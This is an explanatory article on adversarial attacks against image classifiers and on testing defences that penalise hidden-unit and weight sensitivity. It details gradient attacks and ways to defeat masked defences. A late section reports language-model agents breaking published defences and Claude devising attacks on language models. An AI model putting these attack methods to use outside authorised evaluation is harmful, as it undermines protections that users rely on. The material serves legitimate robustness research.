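# Penalising the sensitivity of hidden units and weights as a defence against adversarial inputs

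## Adversarial inputs and the three places where a network can be sensitive

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Typically, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly but mislabels it after a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice. Many defences work through training, and one family of them penalises sensitivity, which is how strongly the network's output reacts to a small change in something it depends on. Because the attacker changes the input, the input seems the natural place to measure sensitivity. Less direct methods measure sensitivity to changes in the hidden units or the weights, in the hope that reducing it will also make the network less sensitive to tampering with its inputs.

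### What a network computes

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, the input x is a row of pixel values. Most of the field's results come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with ten labels. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x contains 3,072 numbers.

A neural network turns those numbers into a label in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes them through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The units between input and output are called hidden units, and the value of a hidden unit is its activation. Training sets the weights, written θ, using a measure of error called the loss, L(θ, x, y), which falls as the network gives the correct label y a higher probability. Backpropagation applies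 the chain rule backwards through the layers to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and training then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The same procedure also yields the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel, which is not needed for training but is useful to an attacker.

Deliberate attacks on classifiers predate deep learning. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace them to 2004, when researchers got past linear spam filters by altering the body of an e-mail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that surprisingly small changes could fool neural networks. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found a misclassified image nearly indistinguishable from the original.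 Random noise was much less effective. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about half the digits were still classified correctly after the researchers added enough noise to make them hardly readable. Crafted changes roughly a sixteenth of that size caused every digit to be misclassified.

### The attacker's budget

Any classifier fails if the attacker may replace the whole image, so a claim of robustness has to come with a limit. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change δ the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring size. Two norms dominate:

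- maximum norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ| over all pixel values
- Euclidean norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the standard CIFAR-10 budget in the maximum norm is 8/255, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). This allows every colour value to change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The usual budget in the Euclidean norm is 0.5, or about 128/255. It is the weaker threat despite the larger number, because it limits the total change across the image. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, therefore means little without the attack, the norm and the budget.

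### Attacks that follow the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the weakness by simple addition. If a unit sums n inputs with weights of average size m, and the attacker shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε·m·n. No single pixel moves by more than ε, yet the total grows with the number of pixels. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies this to a whole network in one step:

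x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and sign keeps only the plus or minus of each derivative. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

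xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is often 2/255 when the budget is 8/255, and Π moves the image back to the nearest point within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The argument is good for networks whose gradients are informative but weak for other networks.

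Both formulas assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network and its weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker has to query the network or build the attack on a substitute. Attacks built on a substitute often work on the target too, but less well. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for robustness that kept 50.0% accuracy against seven-step PGD run on the network itself, 64.2% against PGD run on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% against PGD run on a copy trained only on ordinary images.

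### How much damage a small change can do

For small δ the loss is close to a straight line in δ, so L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL · δ. The attacker picks the δ within the budget that makes the last term largest, and that maximum has a simple form:

worst increase in loss ≈ ε · ‖∇ₓL‖*

The star marks the dual of the norm that limits the attack. When the maximum norm limits the attack, the dual norm of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the best δ is the FGSM step. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and with it the best δ points along the gradient. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived these steps from robust optimisation, the study of how to optimise for worst-case data.

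Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state the estimate as a lemma in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They note that random noise raises the loss through some pixels and lowers it through others, so the effects mostly cancel, whereas an attacker chooses the sign of every change so that the effects add up. They also prove that, for common architectures before training, the sum of absolute gradient entries grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions, so networks that take larger images start out more vulnerable.

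The estimate is exact only for vanishingly small changes. It remained accurate at realistic budgets in the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, but nothing guarantees this. The loss can be nearly flat at x and rise steeply a short distance away, in which case a small gradient at x does not protect the network.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the most direct defence, trains the network on attacked images. It looks for the weights that minimise the average, over the training data, of the largest loss within the budget, max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. In practice, PGD alters each batch of images and the network then trains on the altered batch as usual. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, to first order, this resembles a penalty on the input gradient. The strength of the training attack matters. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples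 at large budgets had no robustness to PGD, while their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack at 8/255. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 study of image classifiers, found that nearly all models without robust training scored below 10% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. According to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, the best CIFAR-10 entry on the public leaderboard RobustBench now has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, and the best at a Euclidean budget of 0.5 has 95.51% and 87.28%. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of clean images right, about six points more than the best entry at 8/255.

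### Three derivatives in one small network

Sensitivity is a derivative, and one can take it with respect to the input, the hidden units or the weights. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and a score s, where a positive score means class A and a negative one class B:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂)

s = 1·h₁ − 1·h₂

For the input x = (0.6, 0.4), the activations are 0.8 and 0.6 and the score is 0.2. The network answers class A, which we assume is correct.

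| Where the small change happens | Change in the score per unit of change |
|---|---|
| Input: x₁, x₂ | 3, −4 |
| Hidden units: h₁, h₂ | 1, −1 |
| Output weights: 1, −1 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| First-layer weights into h₁: 2, −1 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| First-layer weights into h₂: −1, 3 | −0.6, −0.4 |

With the common loss log(1 + e⁻ˢ), each sensitivity of the loss is the figure in the table times −0.45.

Suppose an attacker can move each input by at most 0.03, a little under 8/255. The dual norm of the input sensitivities is 3 + 4 = 7, so the score can fall by 7 × 0.03 = 0.21. Lowering x₁ to 0.57 and raising x₂ to 0.43 brings the score to −0.01 and flips the label. The loss rises by 0.100, against a first-order estimate of 0.095. For an attacker with a Euclidean budget, the dual norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and flipping the label takes a change of just over 0.04.

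Inside the network, the attack lowered h₁ by 0.09 and raised h₂ by 0.12. Each hidden unit has a sensitivity of only 1, but the first layer had already magnified the input change three- or fourfold. The weights are the third place where the network can be sensitive. With the original input, changing the weight 2 to 1.85 and the weight 3 to 3.3 gives activations of 0.71 and 0.72, exactly as under attack. Much of the case for penalising weight sensitivity rests on the fact that some changes to the input have the same effect as some changes to the weights.

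The example also shows how the hope can fail. If we double all four first-layer weights and halve the two output weights, the score stays the same for every input, because the ReLU preserves scale. The attack therefore works exactly as before, but the hidden sensitivities have dropped from 1 to 0.5. A penalty on these sensitivities alone would fall even though the network is no more robust. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar effect when they perturbed hidden units during training. In networks with unbounded activations, training made the activations very large, so the perturbations no longer mattered.

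### Why penalise the inside at all

All the penalty methods share one template. Training minimises

average over the data of [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · R(θ, x, y) ]

where R grows with the chosen sensitivity, for instance the squared norm of the derivative with respect to the hidden units, and λ ≥ 0 sets how much ordinary accuracy the designer will trade for a smaller R. At λ = 0 this is plain training. At a very large λ the network reacts to nothing, including the difference between a cat and a truck.

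An early reason to penalise sensitivity inside the network was to reduce computation. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) wanted to penalise the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input, but judged that this would take too much computation. They instead used a separate penalty on each layer's sensitivity to the layer before it. Adversarial training also requires a lot of computation. With seven PGD steps, every weight update needs seven extra forward and backward passes through the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) projects that reaching human-level robustness with current methods would take thousands of years on a leading supercomputer.

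Another motive, probably the stronger one today, is to preserve clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training lowers it by fitting the network to altered images. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) compared adversarial training with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which leaves the images alone and trains at the approximately worst nearby setting of the weights. Clean accuracy was 76.0% with standard training, 78.7% with SAM and 64.2% with adversarial training in the Euclidean norm. SAM's robust accuracy was better than that of standard training but well below that of adversarial training.

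Adversarial training requires choosing a norm and a budget in advance, and a real attacker need not respect either. A penalty on hidden units or weights does not depend on an input norm, so it might also help against changes that nobody specified. This is the weakest of the motives. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training against one norm gave some protection against others anyway. Early results for inner perturbations were mixed. Szegedy and colleagues reported that adversarial examples built at higher layers were more useful in training than those built at the input, but they measured error on ordinary digits. Goodfellow and colleagues found it usually better to perturb the input.

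### Removed, or only harder to find

Mądry and colleagues described the aim of a defence as a model with no adversarial examples, "or at least so that an adversary cannot find them easily". A single robust accuracy figure does not show which of the two a defence has achieved. If PGD succeeds less often after a penalty is added, the adversarial examples within the budget may be gone, or they may remain but the gradients no longer lead to them, which is called gradient masking. Gu and Rigazio instead held that adversarial examples are unavoidable and tried to make the smallest successful change larger, which helps only against an attacker whose budget is smaller than that change.

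A failed attack is evidence about the network only when the attacker knew the defence and designed the attack around it, and many published defences never faced such a test. RobustBench's maintainers count more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and still consider it unclear which approaches work and which only lead to overestimates of robustness. There is more doubt than usual about penalties on hidden units and weights, because they act by shrinking the derivatives that standard attacks use. Such a penalty may remove adversarial examples, or it may only make them harder to find.

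## How to attack a defence whose workings are known

An attack can miss adversarial examples, so robust accuracy under any particular attack is only an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, because an attacker needs only one that does.

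For a few networks, researchers can compute the true robust accuracy. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, used an exact solver on an MNIST network whose training had made this feasible. They found that 52.4% of the test digits were safe at a maximum-norm budget of 0.4. Ordinary PGD left 55.0% correct and an improved version 54.1%, so the attacks gave fairly tight upper bounds. Exact solvers cannot handle most networks, and on some of those, better attacks have lowered the published accuracy under attack by tens of percentage points.

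The accepted test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. Only the threat model limits the attacker, by fixing the norm, the perturbation budget and the attacker's access to the network. Athalye and colleagues see no point in also limiting computing time, because a network is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. If the designers change the defence afterwards, the attacker starts again.

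Many attacks fail because of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues call it "obfuscated gradients" when a defence's design guarantees masking, and they distinguish three types. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, stochastic gradients depend on random choices made at test time, and vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to use. Even when the gradients are correct, an evaluator can overestimate the robustness of a network trained with a sensitivity penalty, because the loss surface curves sharply or because the attack maximises the wrong loss.

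### Gradients that vanish

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives the correct label. The network computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits, one per label, written z₁, z₂ and so on. The gradient of the loss is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇ₓzᵢ  (sum over the wrong labels i)

When the network is almost certain of the correct label, 1 − p_y and every other pᵢ are close to zero. The whole gradient is therefore close to zero too, even if the logits are very sensitive to the input.

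The two-input network from the previous section shows that this has little to do with robustness. Multiplying its output weights by 1,000 doesn't change the label of any input, but it raises the score at x = (0.6, 0.4) from 0.2 to 200. The gradient of the loss then contains the factor e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the 32-bit arithmetic common in deep learning rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM doesn't move the input, even though moving each coordinate by 0.03 still flips the label.

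A penalty on the sensitivity of the loss can push training towards greater confidence, which shrinks the loss's gradients, and so the penalty, without moving any boundary between labels. Hidden units stuck on a flat part of their activation function can also block gradients.

The remedies are simple. The attacker can divide the logits by a constant before computing the loss, which does not change the predicted label, or switch to 64-bit arithmetic, which can represent 10⁻⁸⁷. The attacker can also change the loss to target a particular wrong label. Lee and Chandrakasan found that targeting the second most likely label generally worked best when the attacker had full access.

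Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy that kept 79.7% accuracy under their gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss. Almost all entries of the gradient were zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective, and an attack using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits reduced accuracy to 41.2%.

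### Gradients that are wrong or random

Shattered gradients arise when a defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding the pixel values. Athalye and colleagues bypass this step with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass but substitutes a similar, smooth function when computing derivatives in the backward pass. They used BPDA on thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Its designers had measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and BPDA reduced that to 0%.

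Ordinary networks have a mild form of the problem. A ReLU passes no gradient while its input is negative, but the attacker's change may turn it on. In one small CIFAR-10 network, Lee and Chandrakasan found that an FGSM attack at 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units on or off. It also changed the selected unit in 20.6% of the max-pooling operations, which keep only the largest value in each small patch. Using smooth substitutes on the backward pass usually changed accuracy under PGD by about a percentage point or less, but it lowered one network's accuracy under FGSM by more than ten points.

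Stochastic gradients are a problem when a defence keeps dropout or noise switched on at test time. Each pass through the network then gives a different gradient, and a step that raises the loss for one random draw may lower it for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the single gradient with an average:

∇ₓ E_r[L(f_r(x), y)] = E_r[∇ₓL(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓL(f_{rⱼ}(x), y)  (sum over j = 1, …, n)

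Here r stands for the random choices, f_r is the network with those choices fixed, and r₁ to rₙ are independent draws. The first equality means that the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and 10 or 20 draws per step have often been enough.

Athalye and colleagues applied EOT to a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. The designers' strongest attack, which used a small set of fixed resizing patterns, had reduced accuracy to 32.8% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs. The same averaging defeated stochastic activation pruning, which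 randomly drops hidden units. EOT is now the standard tool for re-testing noise defences.

### Sharp curvature

If a penalty flattens the loss only at the training images, the attacker's gradients are still correct. But each gradient is useful only over a very short distance, so an attack with few steps stops too early.

Lee and Chandrakasan produced this effect by steadily strengthening weight decay, the common penalty on the squared size of the weights, during training. Against five steps of PGD at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the resulting network kept 7.11% accuracy, while a network without any penalty kept 0.12%. With 100 steps, the advantage disappeared and the penalised network kept less than 0.1%.

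The obvious way to strengthen a weak attack is to use more steps and more random restarts. A better starting point also helps. When Lee and Chandrakasan used two of the five gradient computations to estimate the curvature and chose PGD's starting point from that estimate, accuracy fell from 7.11% to 4.82% with one method and to 3.60% with another.

Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to stall after a few iterations, so running many iterations does not by itself make an attack strong. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and resumes from the best point found if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.

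Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to 54.0% on average over 43 networks, a small gain over the best fixed-step version, which reduced it to 54.8%. It did worse than fixed steps mainly on defences that mask gradients, where a fixed step of twice the perturbation budget worked best. Very large steps are therefore also worth trying on a defence suspected of masking gradients.

### A loss that misleads the search

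An attack maximises a loss because changing the label is hard to optimise directly, but an image with a higher loss can still be classified correctly. Suppose there are three labels and the first is correct. An image with logits (2, 1.5, 1.5) is classified correctly with a cross-entropy loss of 0.79, while an image with logits (2, 2.1, −5) is misclassified with a loss of only 0.74. An attack that selects the image with the higher cross-entropy would choose the one that the network classifies correctly.

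A margin loss avoids this by comparing the correct logit only with its strongest rival:

margin loss = (largest wrong logit) − z_y

The margin is positive exactly when the network is wrong. In the example it is −0.5 for the first set of logits and 0.1 for the second, so it ranks them in the right order. The margin still grows if the designer multiplies all the logits by a constant, and extreme scaling could in principle cause numerical trouble again. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR).

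The loss that an attack maximises can determine whether a defence appears robust. Croce and Hein tested one defence that replaced the usual training loss with a different one, and whose designers reported 31.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left it with 89.5% accuracy, which would have made it seem the best defence in the study. The same search with the DLR loss and specific target labels reduced its accuracy to 0%.

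Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that many evaluations of new defences used attacks that maximised a misleading loss. The input that maximises such a loss need not be an adversarial example, so even a perfect optimiser could fail to find one, and extra steps and restarts do not help.

### Checks without gradients

An attacker who distrusts the defended network's gradients can use an attack that doesn't need them. A transfer attack, for instance, builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and reuses them on the defended one. Square Attack repeatedly changes random square patches of the image and keeps each change that brings the network closer to an error. It needs only the network's output scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

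The k-winners-take-all defence keeps the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small input changes then switch many units at once and make the gradients unreliable. The designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's tests, accuracy fell to 32.3% under the better of two gradient attacks and to 20.4% under Square, which doesn't use gradients. Accuracy was 18.5% when an image counted as safe only if it withstood every attack. Evaluations should always count images this way, since different attacks often succeed on different images.

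The failure of a gradient-free attack is much weaker evidence that a network is robust than its success is that the network is vulnerable. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, whose gradients are informative, kept 53.1% accuracy under the Square attack but only about 44% under gradient attacks. Gradient masking in the substitute network can also spoil the examples used in transfer attacks. Lee and Chandrakasan reported that correcting for vanishing and shattered gradients in a substitute trained without penalties changed the target networks' measured accuracy by 11 points on average.

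Comparing attacks with one another can also reveal masking. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget. Every classifier fails then, so the attack must be at fault.
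- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points within the budget, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' own results. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy against their white-box attack but only 67% against examples transferred from another network. The absence of all five signs does not prove much, because a network like the one with excessive weight decay might pass every check. A plot of accuracy against the number of attack steps would be more informative.

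### Ordinary penalties that look like defences

Masking also occurs in networks not designed to resist attack. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one large CIFAR-10 architecture with several common penalties and constraints. They attacked each network with standard FGSM and PGD, then again with corrections for vanishing gradients, shattered gradients and curvature. The budget was 4/255 in the maximum norm, half the usual size.

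| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | FGSM, standard → corrected (%) | PGD, standard → corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.65 | 21.90 → 5.94 | 0.02 → 0 |
| Weight decay | 93.64 | 31.47 → 20.31 | 0.02 → 0.02 |
| Excessive weight decay | 91.52 | 47.83 → 36.46 | 1.85 → 0.63 |
| Spectral normalisation | 87.34 | 31.50 → 9.86 | 7.50 → 2.25 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 89.75 | 24.93 → 23.18 | 12.80 → 12.79 |
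| Adversarial training | 82.67 | 67.62 → 66.46 | 65.58 → 64.82 |

Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can magnify its input, so it comes closest to limiting sensitivity inside the network. It lost more than two thirds of its apparent robustness to PGD once the attack improved. The input-gradient penalty lost almost none, but its robust accuracy was about a fifth of that of adversarial training. Testing with FGSM alone would have been badly misleading, because excessive weight decay gave 47.8% accuracy under FGSM but 0.6% under corrected PGD. Even the corrected PGD figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, since each attack used only nine gradient computations.

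The same errors can distort comparisons of network size. Making a small network sixteen times wider seemed to add 10.1 points of robust accuracy under standard PGD at a Euclidean budget of 1. After corrections for vanishing and shattered gradients, the difference was 0.4 points.

### Re-testing published defences

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They tested all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, using the dataset, norm and budget for which each paper made its claim. Each attack ran until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

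Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the nearest one that an image generator can produce, and it kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, as they had claimed, while the other kept 15% at half that budget.

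The study also cast doubt on the practice of adding adversarial training to a new defence. With adversarial training, thermometer encoding's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 80% to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the network on examples from a weak attack, so it did not learn to resist a strong one. Tramèr and colleagues later found the same failure in several other combined defences.

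Researchers responded to such results by testing more carefully. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested against an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the better tests had produced better defences, they chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences. Where several shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one, and they reported on every defence they chose.

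All thirteen defences fell well below their claimed accuracy, and most were no more robust than an undefended network. The attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke some earlier defence, without adapting it to their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the designers of all thirteen, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

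Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences for variety, not at random, so the fact that all thirteen failed does not show how often defences fail in general. They also allow that some versions of these techniques may help. But the result does mean that a paper's claim to have tested an adaptive attack is not enough, and readers have to check whether the attack fitted the defence. Adversarial training has held up better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in practice, though it scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other kinds of attack.

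### AutoAttack as a minimum test

Croce and Hein created AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to tune anything. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD on the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label
- Square, with 5,000 queries per image

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks from published papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one case, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. In 13 cases it was more than ten points lower. Any one of the four attacks, used alone, can overestimate robust accuracy. The largest gap between a single attack and the best attack on the same network was 89 points for Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy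 loss, 70 for Square, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

Randomised defences need a different procedure. Croce and Hein left FAB out of the randomised version of AutoAttack because it stops very close to the boundary between two labels, where a fresh random draw can make the attack fail. They averaged 20 gradients for every Auto-PGD step and evaluated each change in Square over 20 passes through the network. They measured lower accuracy than originally reported in all nine tests of randomised defences, by more than ten points in seven. An AutoAttack figure for a network with noise or dropout at test time therefore means little unless the evaluator used the randomised version.

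A fixed set of attacks may also fail against defences its designers did not foresee, whatever its settings. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients, so if a defence masks gradients in a new way, the result may depend on the fourth attack's 5,000 random queries. Croce and Hein themselves call AutoAttack a minimal test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench lists the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure. That paper automated the choice of attacks, which Croce and Hein had made by hand.

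### Language models as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. That is a good argument against fixed procedures, but a language model can automate attacks differently, by reading a defence's code and revising its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents. The best combination of agents broke 87% of defences in tidy code written for teaching and 37% of those in real research code. The best single model named in the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30%.

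To build the test, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code. They picked 211 that differed enough from one another, but could get the code for only 46 papers to run, mostly because the rest depended on outdated or undocumented software. Those papers gave them 51 real implementations, and they added 24 from a self-study course. An agent breaks a defence if it lowers accuracy to below half the clean accuracy within the standard budget.

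Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100% by this measure. AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network from 87.1% on clean inputs to 44.0%, which narrowly misses the threshold.

The agents worked in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try one FGSM step, and extend that to an iterative attack. In an earlier round with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Most failures came before the first attack step, while the agent was still trying to run the code or make it differentiable. When obfuscated gradients blocked an iterative attack, the agent never found the remedy. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

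These scores come from models released in mid-2025 or earlier. Much stronger models are now available, so 37% probably understates what agents can break today. Agents have also begun to invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), Claude designed new algorithms for attacking language models. They beat existing algorithms, even after those were tuned automatically, and eventually reached a loss ten times lower.

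## Penalties on the sensitivity of hidden units

The sensitivity of a hidden unit can mean how much its activation changes when the input changes, or how much the network's output changes when the activation changes. Researchers have called both "neuron sensitivity", so two papers with similar titles may penalise different quantities. We call the first input-to-unit sensitivity and the second unit-to-output sensitivity.

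### Why one factor is not enough

An attack on the input has to pass through the hidden units, and the chain rule multiplies the two sensitivities on the way:

∂s/∂xᵢ = Σ (∂s/∂hₖ) · (∂hₖ/∂xᵢ)  (sum over the hidden units k)

In the two-input network from the first section, raising x₁ by 0.01 raises h₁ by 0.02 and lowers h₂ by 0.01. The score rises with h₁ and falls with h₂, each at a rate of 1, so it rises by 0.03.

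If a penalty covers only one factor, training can still enlarge the other. Doubling the first-layer weights and halving the output weights, as in the first section, halves the unit-to-output sensitivities without changing the score for any input. Dividing the first-layer weights by 100 and multiplying the output weights by 100 shrinks a penalty on input-to-unit sensitivity, because the hidden units then barely react to the input, but the same change of 0.03 per input still flips the label.

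Penalising both factors prevents this. If a is the size of the input-to-unit derivatives and b that of the unit-to-output derivatives, the output's sensitivity to the input is at most a·b, which is never more than ((a + b)/2)². Rescaling therefore cannot make a + b arbitrarily small while the product stays the same. But the bound does not account for cancellation between units. In the example network, the bound is 5.5 in the Euclidean norm for both s = h₁ − h₂ and s = h₁ + h₂, but the true sensitivity is 5 for the first and 2.2 for the second. A penalty on the separate sizes of the two factors is the same for both networks, although one is more than twice as sensitive.

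### A penalty at every layer

Gu and Rigazio developed their penalty after another defence failed. They had trained an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, to remove adversarial changes from MNIST digits before classification. It corrected at least 90% of the errors the attack had caused. They then attacked the autoencoder and the classifier as a single network, which would later be called an adaptive attack. This attack needed smaller changes than an attack on the classifier alone. For a convolutional network, the average distortion, a measure based on the squared pixel changes, fell from 0.095 to 0.038.

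They concluded that training had to make the whole network insensitive. Their cheaper substitute for a penalty on ∂y/∂x, the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input, was a sum over layers:

R = Σ λⱼ · ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖  (sum over j = 1, …, H + 1)

Here h₀ is the input, h₁ to h_H are the hidden layers and the last h is the output. The norm is the square root of the sum of all squared derivatives, and λⱼ sets the strength of the penalty at each layer. They called the result a deep contractive network, after an autoencoder with a similar penalty. In a ReLU layer, the derivatives are the weights into the units that are switched on, so the penalty resembles weight decay applied only to those units.

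Gu and Rigazio conceded that the sum does not guarantee the best solution for the penalty on ∂y/∂x and that it limits what the network can learn. It also controls overall sensitivity less tightly in deeper networks, because the layers' factors multiply. If each of ten layers has a norm of 3, the bound for the whole network is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

Their attack searched for a small change r, with no fixed limit on its size, that would produce a chosen wrong label l. It minimised c·‖r‖ + L(x + r, l), and they set the constant c so that the attack succeeded on at least 99% of images. They therefore counted a network as more robust if the attack needed larger changes.

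| MNIST network | Clean error, without → with penalty (%) | Average distortion, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.8 → 2.3 | 0.084 → 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.6 → 2.0 | 0.087 → 0.102 |
| Autoencoder-based | 2.0 → 2.0 | 0.098 → 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.9 → 1.2 | 0.095 → 0.106 |

The attack still succeeded on every digit, with changes 8% to 27% larger. It used one value of c for a whole network instead of tuning it for each image, so it did not find the smallest possible changes, and a better search might have narrowed the gap. Training the 200-unit network with random noise on its input and hidden layers, without any penalty, raised the distortion to 0.099, an increase four fifths as large as the penalty's.

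Gu and Rigazio attacked the defended network directly, but with a general attack that they did not adapt to the penalty. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that many stronger attacks have appeared since. No one seems to have published an independent re-test.

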